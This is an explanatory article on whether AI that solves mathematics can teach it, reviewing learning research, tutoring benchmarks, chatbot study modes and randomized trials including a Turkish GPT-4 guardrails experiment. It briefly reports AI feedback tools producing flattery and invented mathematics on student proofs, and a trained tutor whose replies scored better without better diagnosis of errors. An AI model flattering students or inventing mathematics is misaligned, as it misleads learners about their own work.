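# Can AI That Solves Mathematics Problems Teach Students Mathematics?

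## What AI can do in mathematics and how students learn it

The reporter Mark Arsenault asked in *AI can do the math for you* (The Star, December 5, 2026) whether a machine that does a student's mathematics can also teach the student to do it. He was writing about university campuses, where people disagree over when and how students should use AI.

AI can solve mathematics problems, but it is harder to tell whether students learn from it, because a correct answer does not show whether the student or the AI worked it out.

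### From homework to the Riemann hypothesis

*AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026), by the educator behind Math Misery?, says that chatbots can solve practically any mathematics homework at any level, including both the reasoning and the mechanical work. A student can copy a question into a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary mode, and get a full solution in seconds.

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates AI's jump to research mathematics to around the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems. On September 8, the AI company OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description breaks down, in a finite time. That question had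 been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of mathematicians at the company.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Volunteers spent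 the next day checking the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, as a result, no efficient procedure using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, although such a procedure exists for its close relative, the determinant. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had regarded the question of whether VP and VNP differ as a warm-up for the much more famous P versus NP problem.

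None of these results is evidence about teaching. The Riemann proof even shows that people can know an answer is correct without yet understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the proof within a day, and in the same statement they looked forward to mathematicians helping to explain its new ideas.

### Practice, examples and hints

Students who are good at mathematics mostly recommend practice. Science News Explores' *AI can be a helpful math tutor if used right* reports on a Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics poll of more than 200 teachers and 1,300 high school students in the United States, England and Wales who had taken part in an international mathematics contest. Regular practice problems were the top advice from both groups, recommended by 67 percent of the students and 62 percent of the teachers. These are opinions, and the students are unusually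 strong at mathematics, but experiments on learning also support practice and help explain why it works.

Part of the reason is recall. A student who solves a quadratic equation with the book closed has to remember the method, which fixes it in memory better than rereading it would. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke demonstrated this effect in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). They had students read short prose passages and then either reread them or write down whatever they could remember. The students who reread the passages recalled more after five minutes, but after a week they recalled 42 percent of the material, against 56 percent for those who had practiced recalling it. The study tested prose rather than algebra, but it is relevant to AI and homework because the way of studying that looked better at first turned out worse a week later.

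A beginner, though, has nothing to recall yet. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students solve algebra problems in the conventional way and others study solved examples alongside the problems. The students with examples finished the material sooner and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. The usual explanation is that a novice searching for an answer has little attention left for the method. The advantage disappeared on problems with a different structure, so the examples did not produce transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a new kind of problem.

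Full solutions help early on, but students eventually have to work without them. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues tested a gradual transition in *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002). The first example shows every step, the next leaves one step for the student to fill in, and later ones leave out more until the student is solving the whole problem. This improved performance on similar problems more than alternating examples and problems did. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues gathered evidence that guidance that helps novices can hold back more advanced learners. A good tutor likewise gives fewer hints as the student improves. Amanda Brown, a Colorado mathematics teacher interviewed by Science News Explores, tells her students to rely on AI less as a topic becomes familiar.

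Deciding how much help to give a student at a given moment is an old problem, which Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a university course on writing proofs, explains that too little help can leave a student stuck, while too much can replace the activity the student needed in order to learn.

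Psychologists use the phrase "desirable difficulties" for effort that helps a student later, such as working through the steps of a solution oneself. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Designing Against Deskilling*, noting that a student who receives a finished solution has not constructed any part of it. They also cite older tutoring software, where students who kept requesting hints until the program revealed the answer tended to learn less. But some difficulties are not desirable, and a student who spends an hour on a misread question learns very little algebra from it.

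### One equation, with help and without

Multiplying out the bracket in 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 gives 3x − 12 = 2x + 5. Subtracting 2x from both sides and adding 12 gives x = 17.

Suppose two students use AI for their homework and hand in exactly those lines, so their teacher sees identical work. Ana pasted the equation into a general chatbot and copied out the solution. Tom multiplied out the bracket wrongly, as 3x − 4, and turned to an AI tutor, a system set up to help students learn, for example by giving hints and asking questions. The tutor asked him what the 3 multiplies. He saw that it multiplies the 4 as well, corrected the line and finished the problem himself.

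The next day, Tom and Ana both have to solve 4 − 2(x − 3) = x + 1 on a closed-book quiz. Expanding the bracket gives −2x + 6, because −2 times −3 is +6, and the answer is x = 3. A student who writes −2x − 6 will get x = −1. Tom has had some practice with brackets, which might be enough. Ana might also get it right if she read the chatbot's solution closely, or if she already knew the method and was only saving time. A teacher couldn't predict either result from their homework.

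*Assisted performance* is how well a student does while the AI is available, and *unassisted performance*, the usual measure of learning, is how well the student does later without it. Brown told Science News Explores that some students get perfect homework scores and then fail the test. *What the submission does not show* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who compared the homework and exam results of undergraduates in linear algebra and calculus and inferred from the difference that students were letting AI do their thinking.

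Asking students whether they have learned a method is not a reliable way to find out. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people who practiced with support overestimated how well they would do without it. A chatbot's fluent explanation can make students feel they understand a method before they have tried it.

### When handing over the work does harm

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool, such as by writing a shopping list or setting an alarm. It is often sensible because it frees attention for something else. *What the submission does not show* raises a narrower worry about AI, that students can now offload the very mathematical work a task was meant to make them do.

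By that standard, the same request can be harmless in one lesson and harmful in another. Using a calculator to find 2 to the power 0.58, an example from Math Misery?, is harmless as long as the student knows why the problem calls for that number. But in a lesson on adding fractions, a tool that adds the fractions does the work the student is there to learn. Maier and colleagues call this harmful use "answer offloading" and contrast it with asking how to approach a problem, which leaves the practice to the student.

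Professional mathematicians offload some work to AI too. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he generally doesn't read AI-written papers directly. He asks an AI for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Kerr still does the part that exercises his skill, but a first-year student who copies his routine may not have the skill to fill in the details.

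The pocket calculator is the best historical argument against worrying that a tool which does the work will weaken the person using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews that pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It is less clear how far the comparison extends to chatbots, because a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot will decide that too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the question as open, which seems right.

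Another reply is that people can let AI produce the mathematics and concentrate on checking it. Sometimes checking is easy. A student can check x = 17 in the equation above by putting 17 into both sides and getting 39 each time. A proof can't be checked so simply, and *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that checking open-ended work can take nearly as much competence as producing it. Students who routinely leave the work to AI may therefore lose the ability to check it. In an early sign of trouble, Yoon and colleagues (2024, cited in *What the submission does not show*) observed students accepting AI-generated proofs without examining them critically.

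### What a randomized trial adds

Comparing students who use AI with students who don't can't reliably show whether AI helps, because the two groups differ in other ways. Students may turn to a chatbot because they are already failing, which would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect. Or the most motivated students may be the first to try an AI tutor, which would make it look better than it is. Researchers can adjust for earlier grades, but they can hardly adjust for motivation or for a parent who checks the homework.

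*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to get around this without an experiment. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to manipulate a plot on the screen. (Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.) After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth graders. No such gap appeared in supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI.

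The team then looked at whether students still knew the material. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who once answered 60 percent correctly would now answer about 53 percent correctly. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. Students seem to have done worse on their own and better when they could use AI.

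This is strong evidence for a study without an experiment. The platform chose the test questions at random, but students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the researchers inferred that use from the pattern of times and scores. The rise in unsupervised scores makes it very likely that students use AI when nobody is watching, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the whole of the supervised decline. If students' reading had slipped over the same years for reasons unrelated to AI, supervised scores would also have dropped more on word problems than on graph problems. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of between 2 and 44 percent.

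A *randomized controlled trial* deals with the problem by assigning people, or whole classes, to conditions by chance. If a coin flip determines who gets the AI tutor, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of motivated students, weak readers and children with helpful parents. They will also be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in later scores larger than chance would produce is then due to the condition.

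Maier and colleagues ran an experiment with 704 people who practiced fraction arithmetic online. Some had no AI, and the rest had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request. Among those with the assistant, the researchers varied whether people saw feedback between exercises on how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skill, and whether they earned more points for using less help. Under the points system, a correct answer earned 10 points with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if the person had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had requested the whole answer. Everyone then took a test without AI.

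The points made no detectable difference. The feedback cut the odds that people would request complete answers by about half and raised the odds of success on the test by about 50 percent. In the earlier example, a person who would have got 60 percent right would get about 69 percent with the feedback. Because people were randomly assigned to see the feedback, it must have caused the improvement. The reason is less certain. People may have scored better because they offloaded less, but the feedback also prompted them to think about how well they understood the material, which alone could have helped.

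A trial's result depends on what the AI tutor is compared with, since it is easier to outperform a worksheet than a good human tutor. The result also depends on *dosage*, meaning how much students use the tool. If a school gives an AI tutor to half of its classes and the students rarely open it, the trial measures the effect of offering the tutor, which may be close to zero even if the tutor works well for those who use it.

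### How large is an effect?

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually convert their results to a common scale called the *effect size*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around the average. If students with an AI tutor average 63 on a test, students without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.2.

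If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile. In a class of 25, that means rising from 13th place to about 11th. A student would hardly notice the change, but it would be worthwhile for a school system that could achieve it for every child at low cost.

The effect size also depends on the test. An effect of 0.2 is easier to get on exercises nearly identical to those students have just practiced than on a general examination months later. And because the calculation divides by the spread of scores, the same three-point gain produces a larger effect when students' scores are closer together. Reducing the standard deviation from 15 to 10 raises the effect from 0.2 to 0.3.

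## Whether a system that solves problems also explains them well

*Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7* (Kim, 2026) tests the AI tools that students in Brooklyn already have. On September 27 and 28, 2026, Hyunjin Kim, who has spent nine years in classrooms, typed 5/7 into each tool as the answer to 2/3 + 3/4. Kim wanted to know whether the tool would give away the solution, and what it would do first when a student got the sum wrong.

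### Two thirds plus three quarters

To add 2/3 and 3/4, a student has to convert both to twelfths, because thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes. The sum is 8/12 + 9/12 = 17/12, or 1 5/12. A student who answers 5/7 has probably added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. This is a *misconception*, a stable wrong idea that produces predictable errors. It may be hard to shake off because the same procedure correctly answers a different question. A basketball player who makes 2 of 3 shots and then 3 of 4 has made 5 of 7. That overall success rate always falls between the two separate rates, whereas the sum of two positive fractions must be larger than either, and 5/7 is slightly less than 3/4.

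Kim began by typing only the question. ChatGPT replied with one line of work and the answer, 17/12. Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave a solution in three steps and ran some code to check it. Both answers were correct, but neither chatbot gave the student a chance to try the problem and make mistakes.

Next, Kim posed as a seventh grader who wanted only one question at a time, with no answer and no steps. When Kim then gave 5/7 as the total, ChatGPT asked what would have to be true of the denominators before anyone could add the numerators. In a fresh chat, it asked why the student thought it was possible to add the tops and the bottoms. Gemini was less consistent. In one run, it immediately named the error and stated the rule about common denominators. A minute later, given the same words, it noted that the student's total was less than a whole even though one of the two fractions was already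 over a half, then asked two questions at once.

Kim also gave the wrong answer, 5/7, to ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. In all seven conversations that included this answer, no tool asked how the student got it, which is what Kim would have asked first.

Kim argues that a teacher's guess about how a student reached an answer is sometimes wrong, because students invent their own procedures, and that correcting a method the student never used doesn't address the actual mistake. Students who explain their steps aloud may also notice the mistake themselves. ChatGPT's question about adding the tops and the bottoms came close to asking for such an explanation, but it already assumed which method the student had used.

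The test can't show how often these tools behave this way, because one adult typed one wrong answer into each tool only once or twice. Gemini changed its approach within a minute, so another seven conversations might well have included the missing question. No student took part, and Kim didn't measure whether asking first leads to more learning than a good hint does. The test does show that a chatbot that can add fractions may respond to the same mistake in very different ways.

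### What a tutor does besides solving the problem

To find that 2/3 + 3/4 is 17/12, a solver needs only the rule for adding fractions. A tutor whose student answers 5/7 has to notice the error and then identify the misconception behind it, and these turn out to be separate skills. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five small language models that anyone can download and run. Given a mix of right and wrong answers, Mistral-7B was the best at judging from a single reply whether a student had made a mistake. It was the worst at identifying which of 55 algebra misconceptions lay behind an error, getting at most 25.5 percent right, while the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 54.5 percent.

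The models were also worse at recognizing correct answers when they were given more of the conversation. They recognized 44 percent of correct answers when given only the student's last reply, but 20 percent when given the whole conversation. Students may abandon a method that works if their tutor tells them a right answer is wrong.

After diagnosing the error, the tutor has to choose a hint. If the student answered 5/7, the tutor could ask them to compare that with 3/4, or to try the same method on 1/2 + 1/2, which gives 2/4, or one half. The second hint is probably better for a weak student, who may not be able to tell whether 5/7 or 3/4 is larger but does know that two halves make a whole. The solution to the original problem doesn't help the tutor choose between these hints.

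The tutor must also decide how much to reveal, which is the assistance dilemma described in the previous section. "Try twelfths" leaves the student to convert both fractions and add them, while "8/12 + 9/12" leaves only the addition. A student who reaches 17/12 after several hints may simply have followed them. To check, a tutor would set a problem like 1/2 + 2/5 without mentioning tenths. An answer of 9/10 would be encouraging, while 3/7 would mean that the student was still adding the numerators and denominators separately.

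### Software that had the steps built in

Before chatbots, programmers wrote these steps into tutoring software by hand. Cognitive Tutor took students through algebra, and Andes did the same for physics at the US Naval Academy. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn et al., 2026) explains that students using Andes entered their work through a structured graphical interface while a computer algebra system checked each step. The software flagged errors immediately, including wrong units. On request, it applied rules modeled on a tutor's reasoning to diagnose the mistake or suggest the next step. A fractions program built this way could contain a rule for the mistake of adding numerators and denominators separately, recognize 5/7 as its result and display a hint that a teacher had written for that case.

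Kurt VanLehn, who led the development of Andes, found large effects when he reviewed tutoring experiments in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011). Compared with no tutoring, software that followed students step by step raised scores by an average of 0.76 standard deviations, human tutors by 0.79, and software that checked only the final answer by about 0.3.

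Later studies found smaller effects. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher, found a median effect of 0.66 across 50 evaluations, but the average was 0.73 on tests that researchers had written locally and only 0.13 on standardized tests. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), by John Pane and colleagues, reported a large randomized trial in ordinary schools. It found no benefit in the first year and an effect of about 0.2 in high schools in the second. An effect of 0.2 is a more realistic expectation for a school than 0.76, and is still worth having.

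Cost and rigidity held these systems back. According to Gohr and colleagues, adding a problem required both a subject expert and a specialist in writing the rules, who then had to check that the new rules hadn't broken the old ones. The programs couldn't read free-form writing, and they tended to fail on anything their designers hadn't foreseen. A chatbot will respond to whatever a student types, on almost any topic, but no programmer has fixed which hint follows which mistake. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Borchers and Shou showing that language models still adapted to students less well than the older software did.

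### Scoring models as tutors

Researchers compare models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks scored by a common method. Most mathematics benchmarks count correct answers. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests tutoring with seven tasks, which use mostly word problems at about middle school level.

The first task is ordinary problem solving. In the second, the model breaks a solution into questions that could guide a student. The next three involve a student's mistakes: judging whether a solution is correct, finding the first wrong step, and reaching the right answer in a conversation where the student has proposed a wrong one. In the last two, the model writes a teacher's next reply, first with a simple prompt and then with detailed instructions about good teaching. Macina and colleagues repeated these last two tasks on longer conversations.

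Tasks with a definite answer are easy to score. To score the replies a model writes as a teacher, the team trained a separate *reward model*, which compares two replies and picks the one with better guidance. They checked that it could usually distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. A model's score is how often the reward model picks that model's reply over a human teacher's.

In early 2025, better solvers were not reliably better tutors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 88 percent of the problems, but the reward model scored only 6 percent of its replies above the teachers'. Llama 3.2-3B, a small general model, solved 60 percent of the problems, and 64 percent of its replies scored above the teachers'. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between solving and teaching, but it can't be a strict one, because Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a model trained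 for education, solved the most problems, at 94 percent, and also had 64 percent of its replies score above the teachers'.

A score above 50 percent doesn't mean that a model teaches better than a person. When a student had proposed a wrong answer, Llama 3.2-3B reached the right one only 13 percent of the time, so it was often tutoring students on problems it couldn't solve. The reward model scores only the reply, which can be short and friendly and end in a sensible question even if the tutoring model doesn't understand the student's mistake.

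All those models are now obsolete. Newer scores come from *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to teach. The model tutored students simulated by an even smaller model and was rewarded according to how much the students' accuracy rose. Software blocked any message that revealed the final answer. It also blocked messages that didn't fit the kind of help a particular student needed, such as a diagnosis of its last attempt or a demonstration of one step, so the tutor had to work out that need from the replies.

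The table gives some of the model's MathTutorBench scores before and after this training.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| Writing guiding questions | 25.3 | 21.9 |
| Judging a student's solution | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Finding the first wrong step | 37.1 | 30.3 |
| Teacher's replies, average of four scores | 52.5 | 79.2 |

The model's solving barely changed while its replies improved a great deal, which is good evidence that the two abilities are separate. But the model also became worse at finding the student's first wrong step, so its replies apparently improved without a better analysis of the student's work. Kim raised this concern about 5/7, where a tool might give good guidance for a mistake without establishing that the student had made it.

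The simulated students got 36 percent of the problems right on their own, 48.6 percent after lessons from the untrained model, and 69 percent after lessons from the trained one. However, they were retaking the problem the tutor had just discussed, with the conversation still available to them, so these gains don't measure learning. People who compared the two tutors' replies preferred the trained model's 79.6 percent of the time, which is reassuring about the replies but doesn't measure learning either.

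Qwen3-8B is also far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. For larger models, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which none of 16 leading systems scored above 56 percent against tutoring criteria written by experts, but models have changed a great deal since. *From Solver to Tutor*, published in March 2026, introduced the KMP-Bench benchmark for problems from kindergarten to eighth grade. Leading models did well on its tasks with checkable solutions and less well when they had to apply teaching principles in a conversation. In early 2026, then, leading models still solved problems better than they tutored, though the size of the gap for the newest commercial models is uncertain.

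The definition of success can change the result more than the choice of model does. Lee and colleagues had their five models tutor simulated students in 2,250 conversations, then gave each student a new problem. The success rate was 42.1 percent when replies had to match the expected answer exactly, and 81.3 percent when another language model judged the same replies, accepting paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning. Allowing for different ways of writing a number raised the strict figure only to 45.8 percent, so most of the difference came from students who gave no matching answer but whom the judge credited with understanding.

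Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, which gives the lenient figure some support. But a mathematics teacher would want to know why students who understood the idea so often failed to produce the number. The simulated students were a capable language model imitating confused students, so either figure is a poor guide to a real class.

Lee and colleagues also gave some tutors a correct diagnosis of the student's misconception and others a wrong one, which made almost no difference to the results. Software like Andes used a diagnosis to select the next hint, whereas the diagnosis seems to have had little effect on how these models responded. Small models may be especially bad at using a diagnosis, and presenting it differently might have worked better.

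### Calculus questions and first proofs

University courses offer a more realistic test, because the questions come from students. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Calculus I course at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne, in Switzerland, where students had posted nearly 700 questions on the forum during three weeks of exam preparation. The team collected 2,738 questions with answers from the instructor or teaching assistants and matched each to the relevant passage in the course materials. They used all but 150 of these pairs to develop a small language model that would answer in the style of the course.

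Five calculus instructors then rated the model's answers to the 150 questions it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was 75.3 percent, and the instructors considered 36 percent of its answers as good as the originals or better. They thought the other 64 percent were worse, but only about a quarter of all the answers were inaccurate, so many must have been mathematically acceptable but weaker as explanations.

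One exchange suggests how that can happen. A student working on infinite series asked whether it was all right to study the limit of bₙ/aₙ instead of aₙ/bₙ. The instructor answered in one sentence that it was, but that it changed nothing because the goal was to see that the limit isn't zero. The model also said yes, then explained reciprocals, positive finite limits and what happens when a limit is zero or infinite. Its answer covered cases the instructor left out, but a student who wanted to get on with the exercise would have had to search it for the point.

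The errors that Barghorn and colleagues describe include fluent answers that were wrong and answers to a question the student hadn't asked. A student who needs to post the question is poorly placed to notice either. When the team put the system into the course in the fall of 2025, the instructor reviewed its answers and could endorse, add to or delete them. In a survey, 105 students said they valued the immediate replies and the close match with the course, but still relied on the instructor's verification before trusting an answer. The study didn't test whether they learned more calculus. (In England, researchers used similar supervision with younger students in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), where human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages.)

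Proofs are harder to comment on than calculus questions, because a proof can go wrong in its logic or be difficult to follow. Teaching assistants often take one or two weeks to return such work, and by then a student may have repeated a mistake in the next assignment. Gohr and colleagues built a system for Imperial College London that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and comments on both their logic and their clarity. The system divides the job into smaller tasks for a language model, and an instructor can edit the sequence of tasks without programming or supply some of the intermediate steps.

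By Gohr and colleagues' measures, the feedback was comparable in quality to that of human experts on early undergraduate homework. On a small set of more advanced and unusual questions, they found some successes but also significant gaps. They report having to guard against invented mathematics, comments too vague to act on, and flattery. Flattery is a particular problem because new undergraduates often can't tell whether they have proved anything. The comparison with experts covered only the feedback, so it doesn't show how much students improved after reading it.

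Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, is far more dependable than a chatbot for judging whether a proof is correct. But Gohr and colleagues point out that students must first learn its syntax, and that it gives no credit for a good idea in a flawed proof and no advice on making a correct one clearer. They cite studies by Iannone and Thoma of a first-year course that offered workshops in Lean. Students' opinions were mixed, and although their understanding of proof improved, the extra practice could have been the cause.

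### Study modes and how students leave them

A *study mode* is a setting in a general chatbot that makes it guide a student with questions and hints. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's version began as instructions, written with teachers and education specialists, telling the model to encourage participation, avoid overloading the student and check understanding. Kim's seventh grader typed their own version of these instructions. OpenAI chose instructions because it could change them quickly, and accepted that the model would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to eventually train the behavior into its main models.

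Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini a week later. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) compares it with the ordinary chatbot on a physics problem. The chatbot presented all the information at once, while Guided Learning began with the first steps. The feature can also set out a study plan for a topic and check at each stage whether the student is following (Google, *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*). Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode that uses Socratic questioning and focuses more on principles than on solutions, according to Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together*. Anthropic offered it first to universities and then to everyone, through an option in a menu of styles (Engadget, *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*).

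Students can leave these modes almost as easily as they enter them. In ChatGPT on the web, a student turns off study mode by pressing Backspace beside the word "Study" in the message box. VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* criticized learning modes in general because quick answers were only a click away. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* also warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

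Adults can make it a little harder for students to leave study mode. A parent with a linked account can set "Study hours," during which new conversations start in study mode, and administrators of some university and school accounts can require it. Neither control covers ChatGPT's Projects or its customized chatbots, and Study hours don't apply to conversations that are already open. Students can also get around both controls by using another chatbot on a phone.

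OpenAI ran a randomized trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries, and two groups could use versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics. Neuroscience scores showed no clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. These are early results from the company that sells the product, and the trial didn't cover mathematics.

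Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a mathematics trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had their usual lessons. An outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics tests.

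Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Plausible effects range from 0.03, which is almost nothing, to 0.49. Students who began with stronger mathematics gained more, so on this evidence Guided Learning would widen the gaps in a class. Because the trial compared whole lessons, it can't separate the effect of Gemini's questions from the effect of working in pairs or having a new device in the room.

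Teachers and students in Sierra Leone used the tool for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 Google had asked for. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students could choose whether to use Khanmigo. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low of the University of Toronto ran the trial with students who were at least a grade level behind and had an extra mathematics period. Some practiced on Khan Academy's website with Khanmigo available, and the rest did their usual remedial work, often with other online programs. Nearly all of the first group tried Khanmigo, and many tried to get answers from it, but most stopped using it when it responded with questions and hints.

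The Khan Academy group still did modestly better in mathematics than the comparison group. Barshay concludes that Khanmigo added nothing, because earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI had found gains just as large. The low use makes that a reasonable inference, but the trial didn't test it directly because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo so that it appears automatically when a student gets a problem wrong. Sal Khan, the organization's founder, told Barshay that he also plans to give students credit for working through a mistake with it.

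Students don't necessarily need a special mode to learn from a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were randomly assigned to have access to ordinary AI tools. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without AI and 0.21 higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it do the work for them submitted better essays, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it the following week. The comparison between these two groups is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the AI and the second group was tiny. Remembering facts about gene editing also differs from learning to solve equations.

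None of these trials compared a study mode with the same chatbot in its ordinary mode, the comparison a parent deciding whether to switch on Study hours would most like to see. The closest is an experiment in Turkish high schools with two versions of GPT-4, one of which had *guardrails*, instructions or limits that stop an AI tutor from simply giving the answer.

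## Turkey: two versions of GPT-4 in high school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at one large high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly a thousand students practiced mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that had guardrails, or with neither, and then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the plain chatbot did worse than those who had used no AI.

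The team first circulated the paper as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, then added "without guardrails" to the title before the journal PNAS published it in 2025. The longer title is fairer, since students who had used the version with guardrails did about as well on the exam as students who had not used AI.

### One session, from the board to the exam

The researchers ran four 90-minute sessions with each of about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven. In each grade, the sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. Each class stayed in one condition for all four sessions. The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. The main analysis leaves out honors classes, which the school doesn't fill at random. Of the remaining 839 students, 242 used the plain chatbot (GPT Base), 277 used the guarded version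 (GPT Tutor) and 320 were in the control group.

Each session began with the teacher reviewing a topic the class had already studied and solving an example or two on the board. Students then practiced on four or five problems. The control group had textbooks and notes but no devices. The other students had textbooks, notes and a laptop that opened directly on the experimental chatbot, where they clicked on a problem to start a conversation about it. A teacher and a staff member watched to make sure nobody opened anything else.

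After that, the students put away their laptops and books and took an exam, usually of four problems. The teachers had written a similar practice problem for every problem on the exam. Both the practice and the exam counted toward grades, so students had a reason to try. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers, so that teachers' expectations of their own students couldn't influence the scores.

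In one practice problem, eleventh graders had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The exam that day asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. The given line has slope 1/2, so the perpendicular has slope −2 and the answer is y = −2x. Both problems require finding a slope from an equation and building a line from a slope and a point, which students practiced if they worked through the first problem but not if they copied its answer off the screen.

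### How teachers' hints went into GPT Tutor

Both versions used the same model and chat window but had different *prompts*, the hidden instructions that the model receives before a student's first message. GPT Base's short prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, stated the problem, and told the model to tutor the student through it and follow the student's instructions carefully. But GPT Base would typically respond with a solution when a student asked "what is the answer?", because that question amounts to an instruction.

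GPT Tutor's prompt told the model never to reveal the full solution, whatever the student typed. Before helping, the model had to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck. It could then explain a mistake or give a hint, starting with as little information as possible and going no further than the next step. It could also confirm a correct answer. If a student reached one without guidance, the model had to ask for an explanation, similar to the question Kim waited for but never got with 5/7.

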